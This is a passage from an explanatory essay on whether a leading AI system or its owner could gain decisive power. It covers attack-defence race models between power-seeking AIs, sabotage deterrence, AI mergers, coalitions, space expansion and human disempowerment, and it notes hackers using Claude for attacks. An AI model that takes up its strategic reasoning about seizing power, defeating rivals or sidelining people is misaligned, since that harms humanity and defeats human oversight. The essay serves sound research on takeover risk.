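METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic withheld the detailed analysis. Other evidence gives less support to the idea of a runaway loop. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The two best agents achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and people were cheaper above a budget that varied by agent but was no more than $3,300. The agents started from code that volunteers had already made 33 times faster, so few easy gains remained, and newer models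 might do better.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI handles in real work at those companies are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest.

Limits like these would slow the leader, but they wouldn't necessarily help followers. If chips hold back progress more than ideas do, a lead depends more on having a large stock of chips and less on having a clever algorithm. Followers can copy an algorithm much more easily than a data centre. The leader can also spend the revenue from its better models on more chips. This loop is slower than software research, but it could widen a lead even if r is below 1.

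### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. This could happen if AI makes growth accelerate, because a country that starts first could then keep pulling further ahead, as the leading developer does in the table when r = 2.

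A country with a quarter of world output would have to grow about 300-fold relative to the rest of the world to reach 99 per cent. Suppose its first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, and everyone else follows the same path six months behind. The country then reaches 99 per cent only after its economy has grown about 12,000-fold. With a two-year lead, it gets there after growing about 770-fold. Growing that much would take far more energy and materials. If shortages slowed the country earlier, the others would have time to catch up.

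Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard. Ordinary trade would work against this, because foreign customers would buy the country's robots and chips and use them to grow. To stay ahead, it might have to restrict exports that its own companies wanted to sell.

However, secrets may become easier to keep. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that no human spy or disgruntled employee can leak the methods of a company staffed entirely by AI. He thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months. But other countries would also have to refrain from attacking it or cutting off its trade. A small nation would be especially vulnerable to losing trade, because it would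 have to import much of what it needed to grow.

### Making the leader share

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Balance of power* (2025) that diseconomies of scale and the diffusion of ideas and technology have kept the largest organisations from taking over. Automation weakens diseconomies of scale, because a few people can direct work that once needed thousands of employees. Ideas spread faster than ever, but people can increasingly use a technology without having control over it. The buyer of a machine could once take it apart and build another, whereas someone who rents access to an AI model can't inspect it, change it or keep it if the owner withdraws it.

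Buterin therefore wants governments to mandate more diffusion. He points to the European Union's requirement that phones use a common charging port, and to bans on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on companies that share their technology openly. People could also build tools that work with a company's products without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network, so that users no longer have to accept all the company's terms.

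How much such rules would achieve depends on how quickly they took effect. If the law made a leader publish its models after six months, rivals that relied on those models would be behind by a factor of 4 if the doubling time were three months, but by about 8,000 if it were two weeks. Rivals would also need chips. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival can do about ten times as much research with the same model.

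Sharing also has drawbacks. Developers would recover less of what they spend on training, so some might invest less. That would slow progress, which some people would welcome, but it could leave AI development to governments or companies rich enough not to need the revenue. Open publication would also make dangerous abilities available to everyone. Buterin accepts this risk and wants more investment in defensive technologies to offset it.

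It would also be hard to make every serious competitor take part. A country that forced its own developers to publish would help foreign rivals that published nothing. A tax on proprietary products could apply to foreign companies that sold there, but it would not affect a developer that kept its best model private and used it only for its own research.

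## Could rivals stop a leading AI system or its owner?

If a leader won't share its technology, rivals may try to defend themselves, ally against it, sabotage its work or negotiate a deal. All of these take time, and the leader can use its head start to act before they are ready.

### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between two AIs that each seek power. The leader needs time to plan and carry out an attack, and the follower, which started later, needs time to build a defence. In their Lag-Attack-Defence model, the leader ends up alone if

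attack time < lag + defence time

They work through two cases, treating each time as an average with some random variation. The unit could be days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag + defence time | Chance that one AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | Nearly 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | About 0.3% |

In the first case, the leader attacks 57 days before the follower is ready. In the second, the follower is ready 12 days before the attack. Defence takes three days in both cases, so even a quick defence fails if the follower starts too late.

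The model also includes takeoff, the time from an AI's creation until it can act independently and plan an attack or defence. If takeoff lasts T days, the leader attacks on day T + attack time, and the follower is ready on day lag + T + defence time. Both dates include T, so the length of takeoff doesn't affect which comes first.

T cancels only if it is the same for both AIs, so the apparent conflict with Bostrom's view that a fast takeoff favours a single winner may not be real. If the follower's takeoff lasted 15 days longer than the leader's, the leader would win the second case too. Faster progress might also shorten the time the leader needs to attack.

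### Would the leader attack, and would one attack be enough?

The simple model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then drop this assumption and let each AI weigh the possible outcomes. Suppose an AI values total control at 100, sharing the world at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if it is more than 50 per cent sure of winning. If it values sharing at 90, because extra resources would do little to help it get what it wants, it must be more than 90 per cent sure.

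Some researchers expect a leading AI system to attack its rivals in most cases unless a failed attack would bring a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or lost trade. This prediction assumes that the AI seeks power for itself. If it follows its owner's instructions, the owner's aims matter instead, and the owner may not want conquest. The United States, for example, did not try to conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons.

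Several rivals are also harder to defeat than one. If attacks on five rivals each have an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 59 per cent. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason for caution, because preparing an attack gives a rival time to strike first. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* adds that if defence is easier than offence, building defences makes at least as much sense as attacking first.

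The model also defines an attack as permanently disabling an undefended rival, but a real developer could keep copies of its model offline and rebuild its data centres. If each attack sets the follower back 40 days and the leader needs 30 days to prepare the next, the follower never recovers. If the leader needs 50 days, the follower gains 10 days of progress between attacks and may eventually complete its defence. The follower's owner may also be a nuclear-armed state, which could retaliate even after losing its AI. The model therefore fits a contest between computer systems better than a war between states.

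### How the balance changes as both sides invest

How long attack and defence take depends partly on the offence-defence balance, or how cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this balance can change just because both sides invest more. In their model of hacking, a system has N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. If neither number exceeds N, the attacker can expect to have

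A·(N − D)/N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the numbers are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search software for flaws, they mostly find different ones at first, so extra searching helps the attacker. Later, the defender has fixed most of the flaws. But an attacker may need only one, and new software brings more, so the defender is safe only if it finds nearly all flaws faster than new ones appear.

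Missile defence may never reach such a turning point. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time, then on average one missile gets through from a salvo of 10, and 100 get through from a salvo of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with enough interceptors to stop every missile, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. An attacker with a choice of weapons would pick one that remains hard to defend against.

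AI now helps both hackers and defenders. In a US government contest in 2025, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in software and fixed 43. Later that year, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing most of the work, though few of the attacks succeeded. By 2026 the leading models could find serious flaws in widely used software, and developers had begun to give some defenders early access to them. Downloadable models trail the leading ones by several months in cyber skills, so defenders have some time to fix flaws before everyone has similar tools.

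It is too early to know whether attackers or defenders gain more. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. That may well happen when rivals use similar models, but a leader would keep its advantage if its model found flaws that no other model could.

### Stronger than each rival, but not all of them

A leader can be stronger than any single rival and still lose to several at once. Millidge compares this to strategy games in which players build empires. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until none can resist, but human opponents see this coming and join forces against the leader. He expects AIs to join forces too, unless one grows extremely fast, and thinks the likely result is a few AIs in alliances of roughly equal strength.

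States have often failed to unite in time to stop a leading power, and AI could give them much less time. If progress were fast enough, even a large coalition couldn't contain the leader. Suppose several equal rivals are each three months behind the leader, all progress at the same steady rate, and strength is proportional to capability and adds up across allies. The leader would be stronger than three rivals combined if capability doubled in less than about 1.9 months, and stronger than ten if it doubled in less than about 0.9 months.

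A group of rivals may be weaker than the sum of its members. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. He won, though it took him 62 moves. If defeating the leader depends on inventions that only the most capable AI can make, having many weaker AIs may not help much.

To stop a leading AI system or its owner, rivals have to notice the threat, which is hard if the leader keeps its best model private. They also have to trust each other, because an ally that receives chips and methods to help contain the leader might become the next threat. AIs might find it easier to trust their allies than kings did if they could inspect each other's aims, but nobody can yet inspect an AI's aims reliably.

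The leader can also try to divide the coalition. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of the world's power and three rivals have 20 per cent each. It needs only one of them for a majority, so it can offer that rival more than the coalition would. The rival should worry about what happens once the leader no longer needs it, but it may accept if it expects another rival to take the offer instead.

A company's own government could also stop it. Police can occupy a data centre without having a better AI, as long as they follow orders and the company's AI can't stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their chips, so their suppliers could cut them off. A powerful government that controlled the leading AI would have no higher authority to stop it.

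### The threat of sabotage

A weaker state might not need allies if it could damage the leader's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will threaten to do this when a rival tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system would endanger other states whether or not its owner could control it. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to dominate the others. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

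A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project, and might then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centres and power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres would be hard to protect, because building them deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could sabotage them during construction. They recommend that states explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that ordinary AI services don't become targets.

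Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch, which everyone can recognise. A state could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Sabotage might also provoke the retaliation it was meant to avoid. In 2018 the United States suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

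The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of advanced AI, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because rivals could monitor these more easily than research by AI.

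The threat of sabotage may also fail because a state that gives in to it is no better off. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) note in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the state loses its project whether it stops the work itself or a rival sabotages it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics rely too much on the nuclear comparison. They argue that states would sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeded, so they would not need to survive a first strike or work out who had attacked them. Vague warnings can also deter, and most projections give rivals months or years to respond after AI takes over AI research. A determined state would still have to spend money to protect its project, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions.

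Delay is also more useful than the critics suggest if the aim is only to prevent a large lead. A state that is six months behind can close the gap by setting the leader back six months. But the leader can sabotage it in return, and if both lose the same amount of time, the lead doesn't change. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either.

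In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough estimates for a case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China's attacks delay American development by at least six months and, if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

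Some analysts want states to rely less on such threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and assurances as well as resilience. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable.

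### Merging instead of fighting

War wastes resources, so opponents can usually find a settlement that would leave both better off. Suppose AIs A and B are competing for 100 units of resources. A would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy 20 units. Fighting is therefore worth 56 to A and 24 to B, and both would prefer a peaceful split that gave A anything between 56 and 76. A rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash chooses A's share, x, to maximise the product of their gains:

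(x − 56)·(76 − x)

The answer is 66 for A, which leaves 34 for B.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational opponents may fight. They may disagree about who would win because each hides or exaggerates its strength, or one may be unable to promise credibly that it won't attack later. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI makes the first problem worse because its capabilities are hard to measure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein emphasise the second problem, that one side may still gain by attacking after the other has made concessions.

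Wei Dai has suggested that AIs could solve this by merging. A and B would build a new AI with a goal that combined theirs, hand over all their resources and shut down. Neither could then break the agreement. But they would have to choose the joint goal carefully. If both want as much of the same resource as possible and the new AI maximises a weighted sum of their shares, it will give everything to whichever has the larger weight. The goal would have to specify the 66–34 split or use something like Nash's product. A and B would gain more if they wanted different things. If A wanted only energy and B only metal, the new AI could give each nearly all of what it wanted.

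Before merging, B would need to know that A had not hidden chips or spare copies of itself. Both would also have to confirm that the new AI had the agreed goal. Building the new AI together from parts both had checked might be easier than proving an existing AI's goal. But today's models don't contain a written goal that engineers could combine with another model's, and developers can't yet guarantee what goals training will produce. AIs that obey their owners would also need their owners' consent to merge.

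If the AIs' relative strength is changing, it matters when they settle. Suppose A expects its chance of winning to rise from 70 to 90 per cent within a year. Under Nash's rule, A would then get 82 units and B 18, so A would prefer to wait. But B can expect 24 units from fighting now, so it has a reason to attack unless A settles soon. If they sign an ordinary treaty, A may demand better terms once it is stronger. A completed merger avoids this because neither AI remains to renegotiate.

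Mergers could also make coalitions more reliable, because three weaker AIs that merged could no longer leave the fighting to each other. But if the mergers continued, they would end in a singleton, although it would serve several of the original AIs' goals.

### Expansion into space

Millidge sees expansion into space as another point at which one AI could gain lasting dominance. An AI could send out probes that travel to other stars and build copies of themselves. After 40 doublings, one probe would become about a trillion.

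He expects defence to be easier than attack across interstellar distances once a settlement has had time to prepare. At a tenth of the speed of light, an attacker would need about 42 years to reach the nearest star. It would arrive with only what it could carry, while the defenders could use the star's energy and local materials. If settlements are this hard to conquer, whoever reaches a region first may keep it for good.

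However, the first AI to launch probes wouldn't necessarily reach other stars first. Suppose one AI's probes travel at 50 per cent of the speed of light, and a rival launches a year later at 51 per cent. The rival's probes arrive first at any star more than about 25 light years away. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a slightly better design would matter far more than a year's head start.

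To get most of the resources in space, a leader might therefore have to stop its rivals from launching at all. Millidge suggests it could do this without destroying them, by cutting off most of their energy. But it would have to keep them from launching for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its own settlements in distant galaxies were secure. Controlling launches for a short time would be easier. One company, SpaceX, already launches most of the mass that reaches orbit.

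The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from claiming territory in space but has no means of enforcement. Rivals would have more bargaining power before the leader launched its first probes, when they could still threaten to stop the launch, than after it had settlements they couldn't reach.

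## Would a balance among AI systems leave room for people?

A balance of power protects parties that others need as allies or can't defeat. Three great powers didn't need Poland as an ally and could defeat it, so they were able to divide it without upsetting the balance among themselves. If powerful AI systems had aims of their own and none could overcome the rest, people might be in Poland's position.

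### Allies among many AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would still be safer with many powerful AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't share those values. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will. People might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

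The argument assumes that people can be safe even if only a minority of AIs are friendly. If people were safe only when friendly AIs held most of the power, a single AI would be the better choice. It would have a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, whereas the chance that more than half of 100 independent AIs would be friendly is practically zero.

How much a minority can achieve depends on how the rest of the power is divided. In Niou and Ordeshook's model of coalitions, a friendly AI with 10 per cent of the power is safe if nine others have 10 per cent each, because any five of them need a sixth member for a majority, and the friendly AI could be that member. If three unfriendly AIs have 30 per cent each instead, any two of them have a majority without the friendly AI and can divide its resources.

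The argument also assumes that whether one AI shares human values is independent of whether the others do. Suppose there are 100 AIs, and those built on the same base model have the same values.

| Number of base models | Chance of at least one friendly AI |
|---|---|
| 100 | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 1 | 10% |

The expected number of friendly AIs is ten in every case, but with one base model there are either 100 or none.

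*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that developers usually build all the agents in a system on one base model, because using a variety of models costs more. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents that sorted cases by urgency. The agents were wrong together about 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and 57 per cent of errors occurred when they agreed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that there is still little evidence of such shared failures in systems already in use. Mistakes on tasks are also only indirect evidence of whether AIs would share a harmful goal.

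Using different base models may not make the AIs' values independent, because models from different companies already resemble each other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that different methods of giving AI the intended goals may fail for the same reasons, though its analysis is theoretical and covers only some methods. More varied designs would help, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that they might be harder to align with a single method.

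Many AIs could also fight long wars in which humanity becomes, in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's words, a "civilian casualty". If the chance of a war that killed everyone were 2 per cent each year, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below 10 per cent after about 114 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively prefer many AIs, but their preference depends on such wars being rare.

### What people could earn

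People would need fewer allies if AIs gained by trading with them. Comparative advantage gives even the weaker of two workshops something to sell, and the same reasoning applies to people and AI. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accepts this but points out that it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. It uses a standard model of output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

L is labour by people and AIs, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is the output that one more worker adds, which is a·Y/L, and the rent on a unit of land is c·Y/W.

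Suppose a, b and c are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI increases labour and capital a thousandfold while the amount of land stays the same. Output rises about 500-fold, so wages halve and rents rise about 500-fold. A person who earned $100 a day and paid $1 of it for the land that grew their food now earns $50 a day, and that land costs $500 a day. Employers still gain from hiring them at $50, and they are still better off with the job than without it, but they can't afford food.

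In the model, better technology can solve this problem only by reducing the land each person needs. Increasing A doesn't help, because wages and rents rise by the same proportion.

When only people work, wages below the cost of living eventually reduce the number of workers, which pushes wages back up. But AIs that need less energy than people could keep working at the lower wage. Epoch AI thinks rapid innovation could keep wages high for some time, and guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

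Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* is more optimistic. It argues that computing power will remain scarce because chips are approaching physical limits and data centres need land, capital and electricity. AI would then do the most valuable work and leave other tasks to people. But if land and electricity are scarce enough to limit AI, they may also be too expensive for people.

### Living without wages

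Customers may prefer people for some work, such as sport, entertainment and companionship. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that we still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than we kept before the car. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that a preference for human priests or poets creates jobs only if people still have money to pay them.

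People could instead live on what they own. In the example, the landowner receives the $500 a day in rent, and a person who owned enough land would be rich. But many people own very little, and *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes evidence that large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones, partly because their owners can hire better managers.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge argues that people could lose control of a competitive AI economy even if they owned all of it at the start. Owners receive profits only as long as managers pay them out and courts and police enforce the owners' claims, and AIs might eventually do all of those jobs.

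Another reply is that governments wouldn't let people starve. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes an argument that they would limit AI's energy use or tax its owners. This seems plausible while voters control governments, and a much richer economy could support everyone at little cost. But *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that those in power would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed.

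### Does competition select against people?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition would favour AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Natural selection can operate on any systems that vary and compete, and species that sacrifice their own interests for other species usually lose out. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls an AI's behaviour selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the motive. An AI that helps design a successor that is more intelligent but harder to understand behaves selfishly in this sense.

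The strength of this selection depends on how far concern for people slows an AI's growth. Suppose one AI spends 1 per cent of its income on people and reinvests the rest, while an equally large rival reinvests everything. When the rival has doubled in size 100 times, the first AI has doubled 99 times and is half as large. Earth's resources would run out long before either had doubled that often, so spending 1 per cent on people would be only a small disadvantage. Waiting for people to make decisions could slow an AI much more. If it halved the AI's growth rate, the AI would be about a thousandth of its rival's size by the time the rival had doubled 20 times.

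Carlsmith considers whether an AI that served people could copy its rival's strategy, gather as many resources, and spend them on people only at the end. He says this might fail because the AI might refuse to lie or cause suffering, and would have to protect fragile human bodies from attack. It might also face "locusts", his term for competitors that seek only to grow and consume resources. Most competitors would prefer to avoid a wasteful race, but locusts have no reason to agree to a truce. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require strong limits on locusts, although the power to enforce those limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

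Human owners may also find it hard to refrain from replacing workers with AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which each firm saves money by doing so, but the lost wages reduce what customers can spend at every firm. The problem is worst in industries with many competitors, because each firm bears only a small part of the lost spending it causes. The model covers a single period and treats all firms as identical, but it shows how competition among many owners can be worse for people than a market with a few dominant firms.

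*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extended the concern to whole societies. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The state of Qin, for instance, gave land to the men it taxed and conscripted. If AI filled these roles, rulers and firms could ignore people's wishes with fewer consequences. AI might also produce most of the culture that shapes what people want. These changes could reinforce each other until people could no longer reverse them, even if no AI attacked anyone.

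*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that the process could begin with people and AI working together. If these teams outcompete people working alone but produce output that reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before AIs act independently.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People notice threats, organise and fight back, sometimes before the threat arrives. Local opposition has already stopped some American data centres. But workers' ability to resist depends on timing, because a strike has little effect once AI can do the strikers' jobs.

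### Can competition produce cooperation?

Millidge thinks competition can create concern for others as well as destroy it. Human kindness evolved under intense competition, because groups whose members help each other can defeat individuals who don't. Anger at cheats also evolved, and it helps sustain cooperation. Societies turned these feelings into norms such as honesty and justice. He expects AIs to develop similar norms under certain conditions, but most of those conditions are harder to meet between AIs and people than among AIs.

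| Condition | Among AIs | Between AIs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Possible if none outgrows the rest | Unlikely without AI allies |
| Gains from cooperation | Likely unless their aims are opposed | May shrink as AI takes over human work |
| Ways to catch and punish cheats | Perhaps better than ours, if AIs can read each other's thoughts | Weak if people can't understand or resist AIs |
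| Repeated dealings and good memories | Likely | Likely, but people may have little to withhold |
| Good communication | Very fast | Limited by human speed |

Millidge adds that cooperation depends on minds having limited computing power. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would pay. An AI that could work out those cases might cooperate only when it expected to gain.

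Suppose an AI earns 1 unit a year from trading with people and could seize 100 units' worth of their land. The lost trade would take 100 years to outweigh the gain. But if the AI also earned 50 units a year from other AIs, and they stopped trading with any AI that stole, stealing would leave it worse off within two years. Other AIs might enforce such a rule to avoid becoming the next victim.

AI systems might also apply the rule only to each other. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. Millidge suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, so that people have allies, and connecting human brains to computers, so that people can take part more directly.

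*When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a reply to Millidge, gives reasons to doubt that competition among AIs would favour friendship, love or democracy. People need friends partly because they can't copy themselves or merge with each other, but AIs may be able to do both.

### How powerful species treat weaker ones

People could survive without sharing AIs' norms, according to an argument from biology and game theory. Powerful animals often cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and usually leave the monkeys' young alone. People protect bees because they pollinate crops, and swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. Fighting takes a lot of resources, and a desperate opponent can do a lot of damage. Greater intelligence would make conquest easier, but also trade and avoidance, so on this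 view, there is no reason to expect conquest to become more common.

The number of peaceful relationships between species is weak evidence about AI, because most are between species that compete for little, while people and AIs might need the same land and electricity. Indifference can also be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species whose habitat people cleared for farms. The brown tree snake could eliminate most of Guam's forest birds and still survive, because it could live on lizards. Bees are safer from people because farmers still depend on them.

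### Where the disagreement lies

Nearly all participants in this debate expect people to be weaker than advanced AIs, but disagree about whether anything would protect people once AIs no longer needed human work.

Countries with large oil revenues are a rough precedent, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive even when a government no longer needs its people's taxes, though Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers.

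Wages could rise even as people become unable to support themselves. In the land example, a tenfold improvement in technology would raise the wage from $50 to $500 a day, but the rent would rise to $5,000. Comparing wages with the cost of food, housing and energy would show the problem sooner than tracking wages alone.

Researchers could test Millidge's argument by letting AIs trade repeatedly, both with equals and with a partner that can't retaliate, and copying the most successful AIs into the next round. If the AIs still kept their agreements with the weaker partner after many rounds, competition alone would look less dangerous. If they kept agreements only with equals, people would need to secure allies or legal protection while they still had the power to insist on them.
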